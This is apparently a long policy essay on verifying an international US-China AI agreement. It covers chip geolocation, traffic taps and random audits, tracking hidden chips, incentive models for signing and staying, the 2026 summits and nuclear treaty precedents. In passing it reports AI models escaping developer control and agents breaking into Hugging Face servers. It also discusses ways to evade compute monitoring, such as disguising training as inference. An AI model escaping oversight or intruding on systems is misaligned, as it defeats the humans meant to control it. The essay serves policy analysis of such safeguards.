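Outsiders can't fill the gaps from public information. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gathered data on more than 500 systems but covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* described its title question as unanswered. It tried to add up every chip China could have obtained, then planned a second estimate based on how much compute China's models needed. A treaty would at least give inspectors the owners' figures to compare with such estimates.

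Chips could also help show where they are. A trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. This is one of the least intrusive checks, because it reveals only a rough location and doesn't require a visit. It works only while the key stays secret, since any other device with the key could answer in the chip's place.

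### Where the 98.5% comes from

Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in enormous data centres, which are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as power plants produce. Investigators would find most of the rest through customer records from companies such as Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC.

The main text of Plan A gives a slightly different figure, with Hamamoto noting that by the end of the first year each side is confident the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute. In the story, investigators can't trace about 1% of sales to a final location, mainly because smugglers kept no record of their customers and owners scrapped some chips. Half of the untraced chips later turn up in data centres found in satellite images. The governments offer cash and a legal amnesty to anyone who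 comes forward with the rest.

A separate supplement models deliberate cheating. It assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that both the diversion and the US search for it are competent. According to the passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, China could then obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The team puts an 80% probability on that range. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, well under 1% of the compute the scenario assumes for 2029.

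The missing 1.5% is therefore close to the pessimistic end of the team's range. But it comes from a model, and the team acknowledges that its members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain. The smuggled 4% is a reason to take higher figures seriously, at least until the deal's inspectors finish their first count.

The percentages also have different bases. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5% of China's chips under inspection, whereas the supplement's range is a share of the world's compute. Epoch AI's figures suggest that China had around an eighth of the world's compute at the end of 2025. At that share, 1.4% of the world total would be about 11% of China's own chips, a figure that would worry an American senator deciding whether to trust the deal much more.

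### What the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to determine whether the chips are training a model or running a finished one for users, which is called inference. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) makes this the first question in monitoring a chip. The draft agreement, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22 FLOP, but let people keep using existing models.

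Chips that train a large model together keep exchanging updates to its weights, while a chip that answers questions mostly sends out text. Inspectors could therefore slow secret training by limiting how quickly groups of chips exchange data. At a limit of 10 megabytes a second, sending one full set of updates for a model with a trillion weights would take about 28 hours, assuming one byte per weight. Ordinary training exchanges updates far more often than that. Training methods that exchange less data would be slowed less, so the limit would not rule out secret training.

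A stronger check is to inspect the data itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every wire that carries information between a group of chips and the outside world. Each tap calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal the contents. The procedure has four steps.

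1. The rival receives the signed hashes, and the data centre's owner keeps the original data.
2. The rival picks some of the records at random, after the owner can no longer change them.
3. The owner sends those records to a secure facility, which checks them against the hashes and repeats the computation.
4. The facility reports whether the results match what the owner declared, in a format that both sides agreed beforehand.

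The rival has to trust the facility to report accurately, and the owner has to trust it to reveal nothing else. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains that the two sides can meet these needs separately, without finding a processor that both trust. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the facility has no connection to outside networks. Zero-knowledge proofs, which can prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, might replace the facility if they become practical.

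Random checks keep the cost down. If a fraction f of the records is false and the rival checks n of them, the chance of missing all the false ones is

(1 − f)^n

If 1% of the records were false, 300 checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. *Fides*, an open-source test program, applies similar mathematics to simulated chips rather than real hardware. In one simulation, a cheat hid a single training step among ordinary work in each reporting period. The checks had about a 46% chance of catching it in any one period and more than 99.7% over ten. The program's developers warn that the part distinguishing training from inference isn't built to resist a determined opponent.

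### How ready the tools are

The engineering firm Amodo Design graded 17 pieces of work that Plan A needs for this kind of monitoring. *Fides* reports that only four were active, and most of the rest had not started or were off track. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes significant progress on the algorithms but very little on turning them into working systems. Server security, reporting, tap installation and physical audits were all off track, and nobody had yet tried to break the recomputation system to find its weaknesses.

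Some basic questions are still open. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya is unsure whether an optical signal would need amplifying after a tap splits it, and whether manufacturers could produce enough taps in time. Few people are working on these problems. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop where about 40 participants drew up plans for the field.

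One of Dave Friedman's central objections in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* is that Plan A goes from immature prototypes to monitoring about 99% of the world's AI compute in roughly three years. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the technology would take one or two years to get ready. That may be realistic for a demonstration in one data centre. Installing it in every large data centre in rival countries, and persuading each side that the other hasn't tampered with it, would probably take longer.

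Supporters reply that governments could begin with cruder checks. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) accept that many ideal tools aren't feasible yet but argue that greater access, such as physical inspection, can often replace them. An inspector can count racks, examine cables and read power meters with existing equipment. Plan A starts this way, with declarations, visits and a pause on all new training runs. A complete pause is easier to check than a limit on speed, because inspectors don't have to decide which training is allowed.

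This is a good answer to the claim that verification has to wait for perfect technology, but it requires more intrusion. A tap that shares only hashes exposes fewer secrets than a foreign engineer walking around the building, so a state with a lot to hide may refuse the methods that are ready now and wait for less intrusive ones.

### Looking for undeclared chips

Inspectors can only tap data centres they know about, so Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police look for hidden ones. The agencies would combine supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, monitoring of electricity use, public information, whistleblower reports and challenge inspections, which are visits to a suspicious site at the other side's request.

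Rivals could detect large sites by their electricity use. The median secret project in Plan A's supplement would need about 1.6 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, if it used as much power per unit of computing capacity as OpenAI did at the end of 2025. Newer chips would need less power. A project could also divide its computing among many small sites, but it would then have to train a model across all of them.

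Satellites can find large buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, but Cottier and Bye could learn little from images about the chips inside a known Huawei site. Satellites are therefore most useful for deciding where to send inspectors.

Insiders and spies can reveal what a building is for. An engineer may know that colleagues have moved to a project nobody mentions, or that a supposedly scrapped shipment is still in use. Engineers need a safe way to report this, which is hard to provide in a country that punishes leaks as treason. Spies don't need the other government's permission, but their evidence is hard to use in public. A government that reveals how it learned about a secret site may lose the source and never find the next site.

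Searching gets harder as the limit gets lower. A thousand H100s running at 40% of their top speed could perform 10^24 operations in about a month, enough to reach Scher and colleagues' strict limit. Even the smallest owners included in Plan A's count have more chips than that. The two proposals limit different things, but a government that wanted the stricter ban would need to find much smaller clusters.

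Much of this work has yet to begin. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor foreign compute without the other side's help, and that government and industry build one fully verifiable data centre.

### What the missing 1.5% could do

Suppose a developer with 20% of the world's compute needs three months for a training run. The run takes 0.2 × 3, or 0.6, months of the whole world's compute. If someone could pool the missing 1.5%, the same run would take

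0.6 / 0.015 = 40 months

Secret researchers might also find better methods. If their efficiency rises steadily at a rate of sixfold a year, the time T, in months, satisfies

0.015 × (12 / ln 6) × (6^(T/12) − 1) = 0.6

which gives about 13 months. The table shows how the time changes with the share of chips missing and the growth in efficiency.

| Share of world compute hidden | No gain in efficiency | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
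|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 120 months | 27 months | 20 months |
| 1.5% | 40 months | 17 months | 13 months |
| 4% | 15 months | 9 months | 8 months |

Progress in AI methods matters more than the accuracy of chip counts. Reducing the missing share from 1.5% to 0.5% adds 80 months if methods stay the same, but only about seven if they improve sixfold a year. A deal that covers chips but not research would lose much of its protection within two years, because better methods would weaken it as they weaken a fixed compute cap.

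Most of the other assumptions favour the secret project. One is that it has all the missing chips, though some are probably broken or held by unconnected smugglers. Others are that the chips work together as well as those in an ordinary data centre, that none of them wears out, and that the project adopts each new method in the middle of the run. If it had to choose its methods at the start, the shortest possible time would be about 19 months, including a year spent waiting for better ones. The sixfold rate also comes from an industry that could test ideas on millions of chips, while a secret project would need some of its few chips for experiments.

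The example also measures only how long it takes to repeat one existing training run. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project expects a secret project with 1.5% of compute to need more than a decade to reach runaway self-improvement and a decisive advantage. That is a much higher goal, and Plan A's limits on algorithmic progress would also slow a secret project. According to one reply in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, the plan lets legal developers add compute instead of improving their algorithms because algorithms can spread to secret projects and compute can't.

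One reader asked what would stop a secret project from rediscovering the methods that everyone else had agreed not to use. Counting chips would not prevent this. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, another reader argued that researchers might find a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted restrictions on sharing AI research. One reply was that most algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. Another was that if American and Chinese officials watched each other's secret research, both governments would know about any such breakthrough and either could use it secretly.

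Plan A instead calls for publishing nearly all AI research so that outsiders can notice a dangerous idea early, even though anyone with hidden chips can read it too. The decade of safety therefore depends on researchers working legally finding few large shortcuts, which nobody can verify in advance.

### Spying, privacy and home computers

Friedman argues that no verification system is "trustless". Each side still has to trust the first declarations, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the rules for classifying what they find. It also has to trust that the other side won't use inspections to gather intelligence. An inspector who looks for hidden chips may also learn how a military site gets its power, or how a company arranges its servers. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement they propose risks leaking sensitive information.

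Hashes and sealed facilities reduce this risk at a site that both sides have declared. Publishing the research also reduces it by leaving less to steal, though the United States would give up part of its lead. Neither helps much at a military base, where a visit can reveal a lot even if nobody touches a computer. States would probably have to agree which places inspectors may enter and accept less certainty about the rest.

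The taps could also threaten ordinary users' privacy. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay on Plan A, warns that they would give governments physical access to almost everything people do with AI. Plan A would let some services delete users' conversations, but only on a limited share of the world's chips, and the essay finds little in the plan to make governments respect even that. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that surveillance would be worse under the alternatives, apart from a full halt, and that Plan A would still work if many more chips ran services that keep no records. That concession is useful, but the user's own government controls the building and could still read conversations that hashes hide from a foreign rival.

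Developers might also hide training within ordinary use. Training a model by trial and error involves generating huge numbers of answers, which looks much like serving customers. To detect whether the model's weights change, the proposed checks repeat the computation with the declared weights. The rules would still have to define what counts as training when a model learns from its users as it works. Training spread over several data centres can also be hard to detect. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* suggests treating each group of chips as separate, requiring the owner to explain any traffic in or out, and checking links at random so that the owner can't predict which will be inspected.

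Inspectors can leave phones and home computers alone for now, because no government could secretly recruit enough of them to train a frontier model. Plan A estimates that one such model would need 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful decentralised run so far reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, even with specialised AI chips. Inspectors would need to check home devices if training became much more efficient or the devices much more powerful.

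### Who decides what the evidence means

Even good equipment will raise false alarms. If inspectors check 1,000 data centres every month and wrongly flag one check in a thousand, they will get about 12 false alarms a year. When an alarm is raised, they won't know at first whether the cause is a broken sensor or a secret project, and the accused government can always offer an innocent explanation.

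Some disputes will be about the rules rather than the facts. In Plan A, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 with AI that keeps learning after its release. Everyone can see the research. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want to ban it because a model that learns new skills later may no longer match the one they tested. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until they agree on a ban.

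*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is raw bargaining, which an agreement is supposed to replace, and that governments would hesitate to make themselves vulnerable without knowing how they would settle such disputes. The AI Futures Project replied that its team had debated how much structure to add, would welcome a better procedure, and still thought that openness plus case-by-case bargaining would improve on the present. It probably would, but inspectors also need to know what to look for, and under this arrangement that could change each time the presidents talk. An agreed test for the most common disputes, and a deadline for allowing a visit once one side requests it, would make the outcome depend less on the leaders' tempers.

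Leaders can also ignore clear evidence. In several of the failures the AI Futures Project imagined for its own plan, the monitoring works but people explain the warning away because they are too close to the companies or too confident of their own success. A president who has staked an election on a deal may not want to hear that the other side has broken it. The best available protection is to give the evidence to more people. Plan A makes the main chip declarations public, so analysts in many countries can check them and a leader can't easily hide a discrepancy. But only a few officials would see reports from spies and sealed facilities, and voters would have to take those officials' word for what the reports contained.

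## How an international agreement could be reached and kept

A government will let foreign inspectors into its data centres only if it wants the agreement they are there to protect. It needs a reason to sign and a reason to stay after the scare or election that led it to sign has passed.

### What would make a state sign

Governments compare an agreement with what they expect from a race. Suppose a state values winning safely at 1, its rival winning safely at 0.2 and a catastrophe at 0. If its chance of winning is w and the race carries a chance r of catastrophe, racing is worth

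(1 − r) × (0.2 + 0.8w)

Suppose also that an agreement would cut the risk to 10% and share the benefits, and that the state values a shared success at 0.6. The agreement is then worth 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. If the race carries a 30% risk, racing is worth 0.42 to a state with an even chance of winning, so that state should sign. Racing is worth 0.64 to a state that is 90% sure of winning, which should refuse.

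The confident state might change its mind if its rival caught up or if it became more afraid of the technology. At a 50% risk, racing is worth at most 0.5, so even a state that was certain to win should sign. A frightening accident can therefore lead both sides to negotiate even when one is far ahead.

Rivals can also both be too confident. If each thinks it has a 90% chance of winning, both refuse a limit, even though at least one is badly wrong. A state that is behind has the most to gain from a limit, so the leader is likely to treat any proposal from that state as an attempt to buy time.

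Leaders also consider their own political standing. A deal can be popular with voters who worry about AI, but companies that expect to lose sales can make it politically risky. In the United States, a formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, which in practice requires votes from both parties. A president can make a political commitment without the Senate, but the next president can drop it just as easily. Barack Obama never submitted the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to the Senate as a treaty, and Donald Trump withdrew from it in 2018. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to ask how long an American promise on AI would last.

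### What would make it stay

Suppose a deal has H years left to run and gives a state a benefit b each year compared with racing. Secret work would bring it an extra gain g each year until the other side found out, after t years. The deal would then end, and the cheat would lose the remaining benefits and pay a penalty P. The state does better to keep its word if

b × (H − t) + P > g × t

The table assumes that cheating brings four times the deal's original yearly benefit.

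| Terms of the deal | Time within which the other side must discover cheating |
|---|---|
| Ten years left, no penalty | 2 years |
| Ten years left, penalty worth five years of benefits | 3 years |
| Ten years left, yearly benefit doubled | 3 years and 4 months |
| Two years left, no penalty | 5 months |

Larger benefits work about as well as penalties here, and they are easier to use, since a state can withhold a benefit without attacking anyone. China is short of advanced chips, partly because of American export controls, so the United States could offer to license chips for data centres that both sides inspect. But American and Chinese negotiators kept chip controls out of their AI talks in September 2026, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

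The last row of the table shows why governments should renew an agreement long before it expires. Exit terms matter for a similar reason. Arms treaties usually let a member leave after three or six months' notice, which protects the others only if the departing state would need longer than that to build something dangerous. An AI agreement could keep the departing state's chips under inspection until the notice period ends, though a state that wanted to move sooner could expel the inspectors.

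An agreement cannot work if a party could cheat and gain a decisive advantage before anyone noticed. That party would no longer need the agreement, and nobody could enforce penalties against it. The agreement therefore has to stop development well short of the point where this becomes possible.

### The Diplomacy storyline

Özcan and colleagues begin their Diplomacy scenario with an accident, in which a commercial AI model escapes its developer's control. Summits follow, and the United States and China agree to limit which models companies may release, but not what companies develop internally.

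Negotiators would have reasons to limit only releases. Releases are public, so the limit needs few inspectors, and neither government has to give up work it considers vital to its security. But the limit leaves much of the danger in place, since it would not have prevented an internal accident like the Hugging Face attack.

The gap between released and unreleased models would also keep growing. If the largest training run kept growing at the scenario's initial rate of 3.25 times a year and algorithms improved threefold a year, then after two years the best internal models would have about 95 times as much effective compute as the best models had at the start. Either government could then gain a great deal by leaving the agreement and using its unreleased models, which is a good reason to take the Unstable Pause ending seriously.

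In the happier ending, Licensed Utopia, the agreement lasts, but a few licensed firms have the market to themselves. A market split equally among four firms would have a Herfindahl–Hirschman index of 2,500, well above the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. The licensed firms could also rely on the treaty to keep out the newcomers that a dominant company normally has to worry about.

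Regulators would have their own reasons to keep the number of licensed developers small, because each extra developer means more sites to inspect and more people who might leak a dangerous model. If the treaty fixed the number of licences, a parliament that wanted another supplier might need a foreign government's consent. Threatening to revoke a licence would achieve little if nobody else could take over the service. Governments could avoid some of this by offering licences to any developer that met a published standard and making every licence expire. Still, Licensed Utopia could end the race but leave voters with most of the problems caused by concentration.

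By the end of 2026, the first half of the storyline had roughly happened. There had been an escape, and the American and Chinese presidents had met twice since, but they had not agreed to any limits on what developers could build or release.

### The talks between the United States and China in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), lists two new boards for trade and investment, an order for 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year in farm sales, but doesn't mention AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* notes that the trade board covers only "non-sensitive goods", which appears to exclude advanced chips and AI. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) gives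 a more positive assessment, crediting the summit with making the two countries' approach to AI more pragmatic.

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, held the first session of a new AI dialogue during the trade talks they led in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. The deadline for the next session is the end of November, according to *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果* (2026), an official's account of the results from China's Ministry of Commerce.

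Holding the AI dialogue within the trade talks involves senior leaders and gives it a regular schedule. It also ties the dialogue to a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027. If the two countries clash over tariffs, officials may stop talking about AI as well.

Trump hosted Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September. According to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026), he wrote that day that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". But the two governments announced they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Their armed forces also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to the official Chinese list of results, Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026).

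The American and Chinese texts match on all the main points except the name of the technology. According to the White House fact sheet, quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), both leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese list uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. This difference does no harm in a dialogue, but a treaty that limited superintelligence would need an exact definition, because Washington now uses the word for AI in general, including systems already on sale.

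The incident channel has a more practical gap. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

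If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese server instead of Hugging Face's, officials in Beijing could easily have taken it for an American cyberattack, and a quick call from Washington might have stopped them from retaliating. But a government would have to make such a call within hours, while still unsure what had happened and reluctant to reveal what its developers could do. Officials are more likely to call if their governments have already agreed what to report.

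On 10 November Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

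Trump and Xi met on 19 November for about an hour, and the published accounts of what they agreed on AI differ.

- Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and make sure that AI always stays under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).
- Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported.
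- Bessent said that both presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The military promise is the most specific of these, but Bessent's account is the only source for it, as Xinhua's report of the meeting doesn't include it. It would extend a November 2024 agreement in which Joe Biden and Xi declared that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons (GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* described China's earlier reluctance to say so). The new promise covers more kinds of force, but it requires only that humans be "involved", which is weaker than requiring them to decide. In Hot War, officers barely review decisions that machines make in seconds, but those officers are arguably still involved.

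None of these accounts mentions a separate November session of the AI dialogue or a working incident channel. The two governments may have counted the Shenzhen meeting as the exchange they had promised, or the officials may have missed their deadline. The known result was a few principles without definitions or ways to check compliance. The presidents' next chance to add these was the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

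### China's aims and everyone else's

Chinese leaders now describe the danger in stronger terms than the Trump administration does. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considered this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

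An essay in a party journal isn't a negotiating position, and a country with far fewer chips has an interest in persuading the leading country to slow down. But China would also give something up under a limit on releases like the one in the Diplomacy trajectory. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) observes that China is courting other countries with open-source AI. The limit would badly hurt that effort, because a developer can't license and supervise a model that anyone can download. If Beijing offered to accept such a limit, Washington would have good evidence that Beijing was worried about more than the American lead.

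The United States opposes international control of AI in principle. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, welcomed the dialogue with China but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan reported that Washington has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. In Shenzhen, Trump said that he would not allow strong regulations meant to control or suppress superintelligence. The United States could still discuss accidents with other countries under this position, but it has little room to agree to a common limit.

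The United Nations has played only a small part so far. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI's risks and benefits, along with a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is due to meet in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel can give smaller countries an assessment that doesn't come from a developer or a great power, but it can't inspect data centres or punish anyone. Binding UN enforcement would have to go through the Security Council, where the United States or China could veto it.

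A few other countries have more influence than their own AI companies suggest. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korean companies supply much of the memory. An agreement that relies on counting new chips needs all these governments to cooperate. They could ask for something in return, such as guaranteed access to licensed models or a say in who gets a licence.

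Countries without such suppliers have less to bargain with, though the agreement would still affect them. If the United States and China alone decided which companies could build frontier AI, a hospital in Brazil or Kenya would have to buy from an American or Chinese licensee. The hospital's government might still prefer this to an uncontrolled race, and would be more likely to enforce the limits at home if the agreement promised fair prices and gave it a vote.

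### What nuclear agreements can teach

The United States tried to put a new technology under international control in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Under its Baruch Plan, an international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear work, starting with uranium mining. No state could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The United States would have given up its bombs once the system was working.

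The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The talks failed, and the Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949. An AI agreement could fail over the same question of timing, because the leading country wants inspections before it gives up its advantage, and the country behind doesn't want to open its sites to a rival that is still ahead. Negotiators could divide the bargain into small steps, so that each side risked only a little before the other had to respond. They also start from an easier position than Baruch did, because both countries already have advanced AI and neither has to give up a monopoly.

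Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they could get help with peaceful nuclear technology. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China kept their weapons and promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably held back the spread of nuclear weapons, but two of its failures are relevant to AI. Inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites for years, and learned only after the 1991 Gulf War how large its secret weapons programme was. North Korea used its membership to build up nuclear expertise, announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a bomb in 2006. A member of an AI agreement could do the same with shared research.

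Inspecting AI would also be harder than inspecting nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount a state would need for a bomb, and it can use that figure for decades. A compute threshold for AI would go out of date much sooner, because the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls several-fold each year. Model weights can also be copied, unlike plutonium.

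The START treaty, signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1991, showed that two rivals could count each other's most important weapons. It limited each country to 6,000 nuclear warheads under agreed counting rules, and to 1,600 missiles and bombers to carry them. Its successor, New START, allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Good inspections could not keep the treaty in force after the wider relationship between the two countries had collapsed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

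Inspecting AI chips would disturb far more people than inspecting missiles, which sit in silos and belong to governments. AI chips mostly belong to companies, which use the same machines to train models and to serve hospitals and shops. The two nuclear powers were also roughly equal when they signed START, so they could accept equal limits. China had only about an eighth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Equal limits on compute anywhere near China's level would require the United States to give up much more than China, and limits in proportion to what each side already had would keep China in second place.

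### Three designs for an agreement

The main proposals differ in how much they ask of states and what they would do to a cheat.

| Design | What states promise | What a cheat risks |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel national measures | To regulate their own developers, without a binding treaty | The other country may relax its own rules |
| Plan A | Slower development, shared research and joint inspection | Destruction of its AI chips |
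| Coalition-led halt | No large training runs or research towards superintelligence | Pressure that can end in sabotage or force |

Sheehan favours parallel safety measures. Each government would make rules for its own developers, such as tests before release and better protection of model weights, and the governments would compare methods. Neither has to trust the other much, because a country that stops its own models from escaping is safer whatever its rival does. China has required security assessments for many public generative AI services since 2023, though much of that system concerns political content. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods fits this approach.

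One objection to parallel rules is that they don't stop a race. A government has its own reasons to adopt a precaution that delays a developer by a week, but much less reason to adopt one that takes six months unless it knows that its rival will do the same. Governments also can't match unpublished rules, and the White House refuses to publish its framework for testing models. Supporters can reply that a country needs trained inspectors and an agreed way to test models before it can join anything stricter. Parallel measures are therefore a sensible first step, but they become dangerous if politicians treat them as a reason not to go further.

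Plan A requires much more. It relies on a threat that the AI Futures Project calls Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. If either country broke out of the deal, both could expect to lose their AI chips. The threat resembles the deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe, but it would protect written rules that both sides had accepted. It is also more credible than a nuclear threat, because a president may be willing to destroy machines but not cities.

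One weakness is that hidden chips would become far more valuable if both sides destroyed their declared data centres. A secret project with 1.5% of the world's compute is minor while those data centres are running, but it might be the largest project left once they were destroyed. A government that expected the deal to collapse would therefore have more reason to hide chips. The other side's best protection would be to rebuild faster, which depends on who controls the chip factories.

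The threat may also lose force over time. In 2029 a president might be able to order an attack on data centres that would disrupt mostly AI companies. Ten years later data centres could be running hospitals and power grids, and a president might hesitate. Attacking after a false alarm would also be a terrible mistake. Governments could reduce both problems by using smaller penalties, such as cutting off new chips or ordering the suspect site to shut down, and destroying data centres only after a clear breakout.

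Friedman's main objection in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* is that two governments might not want the deal even if they could monitor each other's chips perfectly. The plan puts the agreement in 2029, and Trump's term ends that January, so a president whose views nobody yet knows would probably be responsible for the American side. The AI Futures Project can fairly answer that it is recommending a policy, not predicting one, and that governments will need a detailed plan ready if an accident suddenly makes them willing to agree.

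Scher and colleagues drafted the most far-reaching agreement, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would outlaw both large training runs and research towards superintelligence. The halt would last until development could resume without the risks that justified stopping it.

A single country that refused to join could undo this agreement. The coalition would first deny such a country chips, which could be largely effective because the coalition's two leaders and their partners would control nearly all of the supply. If the country still came close to superintelligence, members could sabotage its project or attack it. That threat might work against a small state with one data centre, but acting on it against a nuclear-armed state such as Russia could start the kind of war the agreement is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues accept this risk because they think superintelligence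 could kill everyone, but someone who thought the danger was smaller would reject it.

The end of the halt is another likely source of conflict. Suppose that after eight years American scientists are satisfied that they can make superintelligence safe and Chinese scientists aren't. The treaty gives the cautious side a strong position, but the confident side might leave, since neither would have had the commercial benefits that make a state want to stay. Plan A gives its members more reason to stay because it keeps providing them with better AI, but those better models also bring a breakout closer.

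Scher and colleagues believe that their proposed agreement would have been technically sufficient when they published it in 2025, though better training methods could weaken it later. They concede that the political will for it did not yet exist. A year later the two presidents had agreed on guardrails without defining them, which suits parallel measures but falls far short of either stricter plan. An accident worse than the one in July could change that within weeks. The governments would then have to choose from measures they had already drafted and tested, and a limit on releases is the easiest to write quickly.

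## What the public can still decide under each trajectory

Governments that write an AI agreement in a hurry will have little time to ask voters what they want. Voters can also lose their say more slowly, because the trajectories often give decisions about AI to unelected people. The table applies the four tests of democratic control to each trajectory in its usual form.

| Trajectory | Who sets pace and uses | What outsiders can see | What people can reverse | What leverage the public keeps |
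|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | Executives of a few companies, within existing law | What the law requires or companies choose to publish | Laws, though replacing a supplier gets harder each year | Purchases with few alternatives; labour, until AI does the work |
| Arms race | Presidents and security officials | Very little | Budgets and contracts that legislators know about, but not a theft of weights or a war | Votes, taxes and military service, though automation reduces the need for the last two |
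| Slowdown | Whoever imposes it: companies, a legislature or a committee | The terms of a statute, but only parts of a private pause | Most of it, since development can resume | Most of what people have now, for longer |
| Diplomacy | Negotiators, then regulators | Published rules and declared chips, but not intelligence reports | Little, without leaving or getting the other side's consent | A vote on the treaty, if legislatures get one |

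Slowdown leaves the public the most say, mainly because delay preserves jobs and options. But a trajectory can leave voters with much more or less say than its row in the table shows, depending on who runs it.

### Slowdowns, treaties and markets without voters

A small committee could run a slowdown competently and leave voters nothing to decide, as in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. Experts may be the best judges of whether a model is safe, but they have no special claim to decide how much risk is worth taking for a new cancer drug.

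More modest plans could also leave the public with little say. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want CAISI to set thresholds for the risks of automated AI research. If research passed a threshold, the government would encourage companies to move staff and chips into safety work and wider use of existing AI. They argue that only democratically accountable leaders can legitimately organise such a shift, but the groups they name for consultation are AI companies, their suppliers and organisations that evaluate models.

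A legislature could vote on the thresholds itself or give the arrangement an expiry date. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recommends automatic end dates for governments' emergency AI systems, along with review boards that can withdraw permission. If a slowdown order lapsed after six months unless Congress renewed it, officials would have to justify it twice a year.

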